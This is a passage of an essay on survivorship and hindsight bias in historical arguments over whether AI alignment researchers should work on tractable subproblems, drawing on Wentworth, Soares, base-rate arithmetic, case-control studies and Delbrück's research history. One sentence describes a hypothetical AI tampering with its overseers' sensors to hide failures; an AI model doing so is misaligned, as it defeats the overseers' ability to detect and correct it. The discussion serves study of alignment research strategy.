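# Survivorship and hindsight bias in historical arguments for working on tractable subproblems

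## Why both sides of the streetlight dispute cite the history of science

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially those more capable than people, act as their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems to work on. One camp says that the majority choose problems because they are easy, and that solving them would leave the main danger in place. A common reply is that, in the history of science, many hard problems were solved by people who worked on the parts they could make progress on, so alignment researchers have good precedent for doing the same. The strength of that reply depends on how its proponents chose and interpreted their historical cases. Survivorship bias and hindsight bias can undermine those cases, as well as the ones the critics cite.

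Under one definition, from *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, people have solved the problem once they have avoided the bad forms of AI takeover, built superintelligent agents, gained the main benefits of such AI, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. Nobody yet knows how to do all of that, so researchers divide the problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that helped to found the field, separates two questions: how to aim a general AI at any goal, and which goal to aim it at. He thinks the first is harder. Other researchers work on smaller problems, such as how to tell from a neural network's internal workings what it has learnt (interpretability), or how to make a system ask for guidance when a case is ambiguous.

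The core of a research problem is the part that must be solved for the problem to count as solved, judged by how people described it before any solution existed. A tractable subproblem is a part or simplified version of the problem on which current methods already make measurable progress. Researchers who follow a tractable-first strategy work on tractable subproblems in the hope that they lead to the core. Those who follow a head-on strategy work directly on the core, even without early signs of progress. A tractable subproblem can also be part of the core, and much of the dispute is over which ones are.

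### The streetlight critique

The streetlight critique takes its name from an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is here. According to the critique, alignment researchers likewise choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them would remove the danger.

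John Wentworth (2024) made this charge against most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, had hoped that the field would settle on shared problems and methods and then speed up. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". He thought the research strategy that had spread best was to tackle easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He took this as given, referred doubters to earlier essays (one by Soares), and spent his post on how the field could have got into such a state.

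Wentworth's first explanation is a selection model. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its human overseers cannot check. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob takes up debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and gets toy results that he can show people. He carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is making progress on something but can hardly measure whether it bears on survival. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on easy things. Wentworth adds that the easy things might still be the right ones, but the selection happens either way. He sees a similar pressure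 on companies. The head of an AI laboratory who wants both to race ahead and to have a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's picture of the risk is compatible with racing.

Wentworth adds a "flinching away" model because selection does not explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had a chance to weed them out. In this model, Carol, who also studies ELK, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, which would make some failures undetectable and ruin the usual cycle of trying, checking and correcting. She briefly wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, but cannot think of where to start and turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adopting a simplifying assumption, saying that the easier version will make some useful marginal progress, or hoping that near-term AI systems will solve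 the rest. Most often she does not think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

The second model is hard to apply because the first two of Carol's excuses are also standard advice. Mathematicians routinely add an assumption or solve an easier version to learn something about the full problem, and George Pólya's well-known handbook on problem-solving recommends it. An observer who sees Carol simplify the problem cannot tell whether she is flinching from it or using good technique until it is clear whether she returns to the hard version. Both models also rest on invented characters and Wentworth's own impressions of the field, so they show how a field could end up under the streetlight but do not show that this one has.

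Two and a half years earlier, Soares (2022) had made the object-level case that Wentworth left out, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. His "hard bit" is the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He went through the field's proposals one at a time, mostly in imagined dialogues that he admitted might misrepresent the proposals' owners, and asked whether each would help at that moment. He thought that a plan to train truthful AI does not explain how truthfulness would survive the turn, and that plans to split AI into many narrow services try to avoid the problem. He would welcome such attempts as a supplement to others, but he thought that the large majority of the field, weighted by hours of work, was not trying to solve the problem he expected to be fatal.

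Interpretability was his main exception. Soares endorsed putting more effort into it, but he set a high bar for solving the hard part. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI would have to be designed so that people could aim it, and the tools would have to help people understand it deeply enough to do so. He thought that researchers had set much lower targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the higher ones. This is a precise form of the streetlight critique because it accepts that the progress is real but denies that it shows how close researchers are to solving the hard part.

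Soares credits Wentworth's research on natural abstractions (the hypothesis that different minds converge on the same basic concepts) with attacking the actual problem, but doubts it will work. He guessed that the few theorists MIRI supported would need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He does not claim that any particular head-on attempt will succeed, but he would be encouraged by a hundred fairly independent agendas, each of which would solve the problem if it reached its stated goal. The chance that one of them works depends on how often head-on research succeeds, which is a question about past research as much as about alignment.

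The two critics also locate the core of alignment differently. Wentworth thinks ELK contains a real core problem, which Alice correctly gives up on and Carol flinches from. Soares says that a plan built on ELK mostly assumes the hard problem away. They may not be far apart, since Soares could accept that ELK asks an important question and still reject the plan. Still, theorists disagree about which problems are core to alignment, and the charge that someone is working on the wrong problem is only as reliable as the critic's knowledge of which problems are core.

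Other researchers thought the charge was too broad. One of the organisers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had held up as a model, replied that such a blanket dismissal was unfair to a lot of solid work, such as research on debate and on new interpretability tools, but agreed that theoretical research was neglected. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what it calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that most work in most fields is poor anyway, with a few people doing good work despite bad incentives. Another reviewer liked the flinching model but thought that people can do excellent alignment research by following curiosity and good taste, without aiming at "the problem" directly. Both reviewers were making claims about how research succeeds in general, and anyone asked to support such claims will sooner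 or later turn to examples from the past.

### The historical defence

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave several such examples in 2017, during a machine learning dispute unrelated to alignment. Ali Rahimi, in a prize talk at the field's main conference, had compared current practice to alchemy because researchers used methods that nobody could explain. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working technology has almost always come before the theory that explains it. He said the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He then used the streetlight joke to criticize theorists, comparing the people searching under the lamp to researchers who stick to methods they can prove things about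 and ignore methods that work better. He blamed that attitude for the decade or more in which machine learning abandoned neural networks.

The joke fits either side because the streetlight can stand for mathematical proof, as it does for LeCun, or for a quick, presentable result, as it does for Wentworth. The story gives no way to tell which light is in the wrong place. LeCun was defending devices that work before anyone understands them, which is slightly different from defending work on a subproblem, but his argument is similar to the one alignment researchers use, that past successes began with what people could already do. Defenders of incremental alignment work sometimes add that ChatGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, which came from a series of modest changes to earlier networks, and that these steps led to systems that would have seemed impossible in 2014.

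With the particular cases taken out, the historical defence runs as follows.

1. Researchers solved the hard problems A, B and C.
2. In each case they got there by way of tractable subproblems.
3. So the tractable-first strategy is a good strategy for hard problems.
4. So the streetlight critique fails.

Some critics accept the first three lines of the argument but reject the fourth because they think alignment's deadline makes it an exception. The argument also has two weaknesses before the fourth line.

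One of them is how A, B and C got on the list. If the person who made the list started from famous solved problems, it could not include any failed effort, whatever strategy that effort followed. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter, usually success, while the rest go unseen. For example, the shoddy houses built two hundred years ago fell down or were replaced long ago, so people who see a street of handsome houses from that time wrongly conclude that builders were better then. LeCun's five devices and the chain of models behind ChatGPT also passed the filter of success. Those who cite the chain partly concede this when they say that much incremental work will never enter the final chain.

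The step from line 2 to line 3 also needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can ask neighbours who have had one fitted, but the estimate may depend on whether it counts all of them or only those who hired the same builder. The choice is much less obvious for alignment. The reference class might be all scientific problems that people once called hard, only problems in young fields without agreed methods, or engineering projects in which the first serious failure is fatal. LeCun's "almost always" is a claim about frequency, and nobody can check it without first deciding which inventions to count.

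The other weak point is the phrase "by way of" in line 2. After a success, a historian can pick out the earlier piece of work that led to the solution and describe it as the tractable subproblem. But the same researchers and their rivals had usually worked on several other pieces that led nowhere, and at the time nobody may have been able to tell which piece would lead to the solution. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, can make a lucky subproblem look like a wise choice. It can also make the subproblem look as though it had been the core of the problem from the beginning, so that the success seems to support the head-on strategy instead. Alignment researchers have disagreed along these lines over Darwin, Einstein and Turing.

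### The critics' list

Critics of tractable-first work also cite historical examples. *A note about differential technological development* compares what alignment may require to Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which are hard to achieve without long stretches of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Others point out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions, and conclude that a field that demands steady output will drive such people away.

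That argument has the same four steps with the strategies swapped: great scientists solved hard problems, they did it by working directly on the core of the problem, so the head-on strategy is a good one, so alignment researchers should adopt it. It is open to the same two objections. A list of people who solved a deep problem after ten years of work leaves out everyone who worked on one for as long without solving it, and a biographer who knows how the work turned out will find it easy to say which early thoughts were aimed at the core.

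People who cite the same scientist can also draw different lessons from him. In the discussion around *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, an account of research at that institute, one writer recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had cited Einstein as someone who derived relativity from very little data. The writer objects that the theory would have come easily with more observations, such as the drift of clocks on satellites or the bending of light by distant galaxies. A second writer doubts this and thinks people underestimate how difficult it is to form a new concept, citing Darwin as evidence. The first writer's reading of Einstein's case favours collecting data, while the second's favours hard thinking, and the case alone isn't enough to show how often either approach works.

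Wentworth's own selection model explains why the critics' list is likely to leave out failures. In the model, Alice works on the core, gets nowhere, and leaves for another field without publishing. A historian who later read the period's papers would find Bob's toy results but no sign that Alice had tried.

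## What a list of successes can and cannot prove

A list of solved problems is evidence of how likely a successful programme is to have been tractable-first, but both sides of the streetlight dispute need to know how likely a tractable-first programme is to succeed. Suppose a historian went through every hard problem that scientists have solved and found that tractable-first work had solved 82% of them. She still couldn't tell a researcher who is choosing a strategy how likely a tractable-first programme is to succeed. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Most professional basketball players are tall, for example, but hardly any tall people play basketball professionally.

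### A thousand imaginary programmes

Imagine a science in which people have started 1,000 research programmes on hard problems, 900 of them tractable-first and 100 head-on. If 5% of the tractable-first programmes and 10% of the head-on ones reach the core of their problem, there are 45 tractable-first successes and 10 head-on ones. Someone who saw only those 55 successes would probably conclude that tractable-first work was the better strategy, because it accounts for 82% of them. But it is half as likely to work in this example, and it makes up most of the list because nine times as many programmes used it.

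The list would still be useful to someone who knew how many programmes of each kind had started. Tractable-first programmes make up 90% of the starts but only 82% of the successes, so they must succeed less often than average. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem: a feature goes with a higher chance of success when it is more common among the successes than in the whole population. With T for tractable-first and S for success, the theorem gives

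P(S | T) = P(S) × P(T | S) / P(T)

where P(S | T) means the probability of success given that a programme is tractable-first. In the example, 5.5% of all programmes succeed, and 5.5% × 0.818 / 0.90 gives back the 5% we started with.

The list supplies P(T | S) but contains no information about P(T), and which approach is the better bet can depend on P(T). If 750 of the programmes had been tractable-first and 250 head-on, the same 55 successes, 82% of them tractable-first, would give success rates of 6% and 4%, making tractable-first work the better bet.

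Attempts are hard to count even where records are good. Lifchits and colleagues use the example of whether college dropouts are more likely to found very valuable companies. When they looked up how common dropping out is, one article reported that 57% of students had not finished after six years and 33% had left altogether, but neither figure was for people who start companies. A historian of science would have a harder time, because she would have to decide whether a doctoral student who spent one year on a famous problem and then changed topic had started a research programme, and how to count a group that tried both strategies.

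The missing denominator matters in real arguments about alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt about Paul Christiano's mathematical approach because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", and expects the alignment of deep learning systems to come about similarly. But if nearly everyone in deep learning was doing empirical work, nearly all the progress would be empirical even if theoretical attempts produced just as much on average. The argument is stronger if many able theorists worked on deep learning for years and contributed little. That may well be true, but then the evidence is the theorists' failures, which would need to be counted.

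### What forgetting does to the numbers

Nobody has a register of every programme that started, and people remember most of the successes but only a few of the failures. Suppose that in the imaginary science they remember 80% of successes and 2% of failures, whichever strategy the programme followed.

| | Tractable-first | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes started | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 45 | 10 |
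| Failures | 855 | 90 |
| True success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Successes people remember (80%) | 36 | 8 |
| Failures people remember (2%) | 17.1 | 1.8 |
| Apparent success rate | 68% | 82% |

Someone who reasons from remembered cases would give a tractable-first programme about a two in three chance of success, nearly fourteen times the true figure. Head-on programmes actually succeed twice as often as tractable-first ones, but among remembered cases their success rate is only 1.2 times as high. Anyone who relies on memory will therefore be far too optimistic about both strategies and miss most of the difference between them, even if everything they remember about each case is true.

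### Sampling failures as well as successes

This kind of forgetting does not change the odds ratio. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which is 45/855, or about 0.053, for tractable-first programmes and 10/90, or about 0.111, for head-on programmes. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.47, and a value below 1 means that tractable-first work does worse. Among the remembered cases, the odds are 36/17.1 and 8/1.8, both far too high, but their ratio is still 0.47. Forgetting shrinks both groups of successes by one factor and both groups of failures by another, so the factors cancel.

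Medical researchers use case-control studies to find out what goes with a rare disease. They collect people who have the disease (the cases) and a sample of people who do not (the controls), then compare how common some exposure is in each group. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the same design to political scientists who study war. Their data covered every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were wars. They showed that a researcher can take all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, apply a correction, and save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

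King and Zeng also thought that both camps in their own field were partly right. Scholars who studied only wars had the most informative cases, since a researcher learns more from one more war than from one more year of peace between two countries that barely deal with each other, but they had no controls. Similarly, historians who study great discoveries have the valuable half of the data but lack a sample of failures.

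In the imaginary science, a historian could study all 55 successes and a random one in five of the failures, which would give her 171 tractable-first failures and 18 head-on ones. The odds ratio would be (45/171) / (10/18), or 0.47, and she would study 244 programmes instead of 1,000. Her sample would have about three failures for each success, and King and Zeng think it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five. But she would need a list of failures to draw from, and such lists hardly exist for the history of science.

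She would not learn the success rates themselves. In her sample, 45 of the 216 tractable-first programmes succeed, or 21%, but that figure is so high only because she drew one failure in five. To recover the true 5%, she would need to know what fraction of all programmes succeeded, as King and Zeng (2002) explain in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*. They also warn that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. Success is rare in this example, so the odds ratio of 0.47 is close to the true ratio of 0.5. But the odds ratio would also be 0.47 if a tractable-first strategy worked 50% of the time and a head-on strategy worked 68% of the time. A researcher who was better suited to tractable-first work could reasonably ignore a difference of that size, but she would find it harder to ignore a strategy that doubled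 a small chance of success.

### When people remember some failures better than others

The factors cancel only if people forget both kinds of failure at the same rate. If people instead remember 10% of failed head-on programmes and still only 2% of failed tractable-first ones, they remember 9 head-on failures rather than 1.8. The head-on odds drop to 8/9, and the odds ratio rises to 2.4. This difference in memory is plausible, because a scientist who spends twenty years failing to solve a famous problem makes a better story than a laboratory whose modest results led nowhere. Tractable-first work then looks like a much better strategy, although the programmes' actual results haven't changed.

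As long as people remember successes of both kinds equally well, the distortion follows a simple formula:

apparent odds ratio = true odds ratio × (share of head-on failures remembered / share of tractable-first failures remembered)

The second factor is 5 in this case, and 0.47 × 5 is about 2.4. A much smaller factor is enough to hide the difference. If people remember slightly over 4% of head-on failures and 2% of tractable-first ones, the two strategies look equally good.

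King and Zeng describe the same mistake in medicine. A researcher compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have liver cancer. Besides having the disease, the patients have sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, and any of these could produce a difference between the groups. One remedy is to take the controls from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, though the results then hold only for health-conscious people with similar symptoms. A historian who took her successes from textbooks and her failures from biographies of famous scientists would make the researcher's mistake, because a failure appears in those biographies only if the scientist was famous enough to have one written.

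The error could just as easily run in the other direction. People may forget researchers like Wentworth's Alice, who quit without publishing, more readily than those like Bob, who leave toy results behind. If they remember 0.5% of failures like Alice's and 2% of failures like Bob's, the odds ratio falls to 0.12, and the head-on strategy looks far better than it is. Nobody can tell which strategy a list of remembered cases is biased toward without evidence about which failures people forget.

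### Why bold strategies look good among winners

Survivorship bias can favour the head-on strategy, according to a well-known argument in management research. Managers learn from other firms, but they can observe only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Denrell (2003) argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it has no relation to performance among all the firms that ever tried it. He expected that, among survivors, unreliable and uninformed practices would look better than reliable and informed ones, and concentrated bets would look better than diversified ones.

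Risk makes outcomes vary more. Suppose 100 cautious research programmes each produce results worth 1 unit, while only one of 100 bold programmes produces anything, and its results are worth 100 units. The average is 1 unit in both groups. A book about discoveries worth more than 50 units would cover only the successful bold programme. A reader who wanted to do well on average would wrongly conclude from it that bold programmes are the better choice.

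Krakovsky (2004) reported in an article for Stanford's business school that Denrell came to the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that such entrepreneurs were unusually persistent, did not give up after early failures and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that someone would need exactly those traits to fail spectacularly, because a person without them would abandon a bad idea early. Similarly, some of the greatest successes require persistence, but so does working on the core of a scientific problem for ten years without results.

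This is the trouble with the critics' list of Darwins and Einsteins. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* observes that Einstein did his early work on a new paradigm largely alone. To draw advice from that, we would have to know how many other physicists worked alone on deep questions in those years and what became of them. (The commenter does not make much of Einstein's solitude, and adds that better collaboration might have sped him up.)

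Wentworth's more recent evidence has a similar problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he says that some people, most notably physicists, can make progress on the core problems, and he cites the crowd at the ILIAD conference as an example. He says selection was not driving these people out, because many of them were working and making progress. But people who had tried the core problems, got nowhere and left would have been much less likely to attend. If Wentworth is right about the attendees' progress, they show that some people can make progress on what he considers the core problems. He also advises recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, but whether that is good advice depends on how many such people would make progress if they tried.

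*When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* draws a practical lesson from this kind of selection. It advises founders in fields where luck matters a lot to study companies that have done well but not exceptionally well, since these have probably taken fewer risks and are more likely to have succeeded through skill. In science, this would mean learning from productive researchers who are unknown outside their field. That seems like good advice for someone who wants a solid career, but less so for someone who wants to solve one particular problem.

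It matters a lot which of these the reader wants. If only results worth more than 50 units count, the bold programmes in the example are better, because they sometimes produce such results and the cautious ones never do. Someone who read the book's one chapter would then be right to favour bold programmes. A critic who thinks that partial progress on alignment is worth almost nothing can therefore say that Denrell's argument does not apply to him. He would be right that bold programmes are better, but he still could not learn from the book that 99 of the 100 bold programmes produced nothing, and he would want to know that before he advised a whole field to copy the hundredth.

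### Selection by story, and what it does to readers

The 82% in the imaginary science came from a complete list of successes. People who argue from history usually offer four or five cases, chosen because they fit the point. Lifchits and colleagues call this selection on the independent variable, to distinguish it from looking only at successes, which is selection on the dependent variable. They illustrate both with an invented population of successes and failures, some of which share an arbitrary feature. The feature is more common among failures, and only 6 of the 17 successes have it. But an author who picks five of the successes can easily end up with four that have it, and readers will think the feature explains success.

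In the imaginary science, two authors could each write an accurate book, one using five of the 10 head-on successes and the other using five of the 45 tractable-first successes. Even an author who drew five of the 55 successes at random would get five tractable-first cases about 35% of the time, so a short list with no exceptions is weak evidence even when its author chose the cases fairly.

Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people properly discount such lists in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 1,650 people online and told them about "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars. One group saw five unicorns (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each with a founder who had graduated from college. Another saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. A third group saw no examples. Everyone then bet on which of two unnamed founders,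 a graduate or a dropout, had started a unicorn, and a correct choice earned a dollar.

The researchers took several steps to discourage participants from relying on the examples. They told participants that not everyone believed graduates (or dropouts) did better and that there were plenty of counterexamples. Participants had to answer questions testing whether they understood this, including one on whether the companies had been picked because of their founders' education. They also had to acknowledge that the two founders in the bet would come from a representative database that excluded the companies they had seen. The main analysis dropped anyone who got any of this wrong, which left 1,317 people.

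The share of people who bet on the graduate was 87% among those who had seen graduates, 47% among those who had seen no examples, and 32% among those who had seen dropouts. Seeing graduates therefore raised the share by 40 percentage points, while seeing dropouts lowered it by 15. Most people in each group were at least fairly confident in their bets. Many also gave causes that nobody had suggested to them, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are creative. These explanations tended to favour whichever kind of founder the person had seen. Graduates were favoured in 85% of the explanations from people who had seen graduates, compared with 38% of those from people who had seen dropouts.

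According to Lifchits and colleagues, participants should have ignored the examples. Participants knew that someone had picked the companies to fit a pattern, so the five cases showed only that such founders exist. A gap of 55 points remained despite the warnings. Everyone who saw examples also got the warnings, so the experiment does not show how much the warnings helped. The researchers expect richer stories without warnings to sway people even more, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also cite earlier studies in which prompting people to think about evidence they had not seen reduced such errors.

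The 55 points may not carry over to other settings. People had to choose one founder or the other, which can turn a slight leaning into a full vote. The money was a weak incentive, since the researchers put each founder's chance of having built a unicorn at one in 500. Some participants may have answered as they thought the experimenters wanted. Few said so (3.1% of those who saw dropouts and 1.6% of those who saw graduates), but people do not always notice or admit it. Most participants also probably knew little about the subject they were betting on, whereas an alignment researcher who has read a lot of history can at least think of counterexamples.

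I still expect the effect to carry over in some form, because the lists in the alignment dispute come with good explanations, which makes them more persuasive than a table of five names. It is easy to see why a scientist might learn from small solvable problems, and also why one might have to ignore them. An author who admits that the examples are cherry-picked and then uses them anyway gives readers about as much protection as the participants had.

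### What one case can establish

A list of successes can refute a claim that something never happens. If a critic says that work on tractable subproblems never leads to the core of a hard problem, one sound case proves the critic wrong. It does not matter how the case was selected, because a counterexample does not have to be typical. Likewise, one success from head-on work refutes the claim that such work is always a waste of time. A case can also refute a claim about what is necessary, for example that nobody can solve a hard problem without first spending years on its core.

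Several sound cases also put a lower bound on the success rate, if we have an upper bound on the number of attempts. If a historian verifies five tractable-first successes and is sure there were at most 900 tractable-first programmes, the success rate is at least 5/900, or a little over half a percent. The true rate in the imaginary science is nine times that. Nobody has a good upper bound for real science, so there the successes show only that the rate is above zero.

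Few people in the alignment dispute make claims that a single case could refute. Wentworth allows that the easy problems might be the right ones, and Soares argues about each plan separately. A case from the history of physics is relevant to the cruder critique that an easy problem must be the wrong one, but not to whether a particular plan would survive the sharp left turn.

Even for that purpose, the case is sound only if the researchers took up the subproblem because they could make progress on it, their work on it contributed to the eventual solution, and what they finally solved was what people had called the core beforehand. A historian who starts from the solution can easily get any of these wrong.

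## How stalled research programmes drop out of the record

A research programme is a sustained effort on a stated problem, by a stated strategy, with a start that a historian can date. A stalled programme made progress on subproblems but stopped before solving the core problem. Most failures of the tractable-first strategy will look like this, but they are hard to find because researchers, textbook authors and philosophers all leave them out, mostly for good reasons of their own.

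### From the laboratory to the textbook

Some work disappears because nobody writes it up. Even researchers with good results put this off. The geneticist Seymour Benzer recalled that he and his colleagues in Max Delbrück's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology were too keen on experiments to write. Delbrück took them to a marine station for three days and made them finish their papers, according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. A group whose results lead nowhere has less reason to write and often has nobody to insist on it.

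Private papers tend to survive only if someone later wants them. In 1943 the bacteriologist Oswald Avery wrote his brother a long letter about his evidence that DNA can pass on a hereditary trait in bacteria. Years later Delbrück wanted to read from it at a symposium, and the brother and his wife spent a week searching old boxes for it, as Delbrück told an interviewer for Caltech in 1978. They did this because the letter described a great discovery, and they probably would have left a letter about a year of failed work in its box.

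Research programmes can also stall because researchers die or change fields. Delbrück's best-known work was on bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had laid the foundations of modern phage research before him, but Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields soon afterwards, and neither left students to carry on. Emory Ellis, who introduced Delbrück to phages, went back to studying tumours in mice after they had worked together for a year. Hayes credits Delbrück alone with keeping the research going at that point. Delbrück had become involved only because he missed a seminar by Ellis and went to ask him what it was about. If he had attended the seminar and forgotten it, the earlier phage work might now count as a stalled programme that few people remember.

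Textbooks also leave out work on abandoned questions. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn described this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in a chapter on "the invisibility of revolutions". When scientists replace one theory with another, textbook authors rewrite their books and mention only the older work that readers can easily see as contributing to the problems the new theory solves. The scientists they still mention then appear to have worked on today's questions all along. John Dalton, for example, later said he had been interested from early on in the proportions in which chemicals combine, the problem whose solution made him famous. Kuhn thought that Dalton had started from questions in meteorology and physics about how gases mix and dissolve, and had come to the chemical problem only when his creative work was nearly finished.

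Kuhn thought textbooks had a good reason to leave out work that did not lead to the current theory, since covering it would slow down students who need to learn that theory. But scientists also get much of their picture of the past from these books. Delbrück was harsher, telling the Caltech interviewer that most textbook accounts of how science develops were "completely asinine" because real progress is so disorderly. Kuhn's argument applies best to programmes whose questions were abandoned after a change of theory. If scientists still ask the question, specialists may go on citing a stalled programme for decades, though outsiders will rarely hear of it.

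### How a few cases became the standard ones

Philosophers who write about scientific method keep reusing the same stock of historical cases. Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, found that this stock had grown haphazardly. Each philosopher chose examples that suited a particular argument, later philosophers reused the familiar ones, and nobody was responsible for making sure the whole collection was representative.

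Philosophers used the story of a bright spot in the shadow of a disc to argue that a theory deserves more credit for predicting something new than for explaining something already known. In the usual version, physicists of the early 1800s disagreed about whether light consists of particles or waves. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize competition on diffraction, the way light spreads around obstacles, and Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered with a wave theory. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed in particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot, and the wave theory won.

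The philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources in 1989 and found a much less dramatic story. Fresnel had only one rival for the prize, whose entry was mediocre. In the prize citation, the committee avoided the question of what light is and praised Fresnel's experimental techniques and methods of calculation. The judges who believed in particles kept believing in them for some time. The committee was most impressed by how easily the theory explained diffraction at a straight edge, which physicists already knew about. The bright spot seems to have played at most a minor part in the acceptance of the wave theory.

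The story had lasted so long partly because it entered the debate early. John Stuart Mill and William Whewell were already using wave optics to argue about prediction in the mid-1800s, and Bolinska and Martin think that examples from the start of a debate influence it disproportionately. They also found that cases tend to feature prominent scientists, that philosophers use cases they already know, and that some choices are a matter of taste. Imre Lakatos, who argued that good research programmes predict new facts, took his examples from programmes he admired. Most standard cases involve revolutionary science rather than ordinary work, and many come from physics.

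The story of the bright spot does not need to be accurate if a philosopher uses it only to illustrate what a prediction is. But from about the 1960s, philosophers increasingly used historical cases as evidence for how science works, and they often kept the old examples. The same problem arises in the alignment dispute. Darwin, Einstein and the steam engine are useful for explaining what someone means by a research strategy, but people also cite them as evidence that the strategy works.

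Checking a standard case does not always weaken it. In 1919 Arthur Eddington reported that starlight bends near the sun as Einstein had predicted, and critics later claimed that he had thrown out inconvenient data, perhaps for political reasons. Other historians have since argued that he had good grounds for distrusting the measurements he discarded. In an earlier paper, *Negotiating History*, Bolinska and Martin (2019) accepted that philosophers can cherry-pick such cases but thought that the academic community could correct for it by pointing to counterexamples and unrepresentative choices. That works well when the evidence is in an archive, as it was for Fresnel's prize, but less well when the counterexample is a stalled programme, because a critic first has to have heard of it. The three stalled programmes below are well documented.

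### Delbrück's second organism

Delbrück trained as a physicist and went into biology to find out what genes are and how they copy themselves. He wanted the simplest living thing in which he could study reproduction, and phages suited him. A single particle infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles. Ellis could count them with basic equipment because each particle left a visible clear patch on a plate of bacteria.

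This gave Delbrück a tractable subproblem, and he made quick progress on it. He and Ellis worked out how to time the phage's life cycle. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria showed that bacteria become resistant to phages by mutation. If contact with the phage caused the resistance, separate cultures should have contained similar numbers of resistant bacteria, apart from sampling error. Instead the numbers varied widely, as they should if the bacteria had mutated at random beforehand, because a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants. Delbrück also persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria, which made their results comparable. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a phage's DNA enters the bacterium while most of its protein stays outside, and in 1953 James Watson, who had been Luria's student, and Francis Crick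 described the structure of DNA.

The phage workers did not do all of this alone. In 1944 Avery had published good evidence that genes were made of DNA, using biochemistry, which Delbrück and Luria had little taste for. Delbrück had hoped the study of life would uncover new laws of physics, and it did not. But by 1953 biologists knew what genes were made of and could see how they might be copied, and work on a very simple organism had contributed a great deal.

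Around 1950 Delbrück decided that phage research was in good hands and turned to the problem of how living things convert a stimulus such as light into a response. The Nobel Prize organisation's biography, *Max Delbrück*, describes his goal as clarifying the molecular nature of the first step in how sense organs work. He again looked for a simple organism, beginning with a purple bacterium that was supposed to detect a 10% difference in brightness over a billionfold range of light. His first graduate student found that the range was about a hundredfold. Delbrück then settled on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks grow towards light, against gravity, into the wind and away from nearby objects. The stalks adapt to about as wide a range of brightness as the human eye. In his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (1969), he said he believed that essential progress on this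 problem would need a suitable microorganism, as it had in genetics.

He worked on the fungus from 1953 until he died in 1981. In 1956 he and Werner Reichardt published a model of how it adapts to light. The model influenced research on other senses, but later work found that it held only for adaptation to the dark at normal intensities. He and his colleagues gathered good evidence that the fungus's light-detecting molecule is a flavin (a relative of vitamin B2) rather than a carotene, but they did not identify the exact compound. Other members of the group isolated many mutants that respond abnormally to light. Even so, Hayes concluded that there had been no major breakthrough in understanding the basic mechanism.

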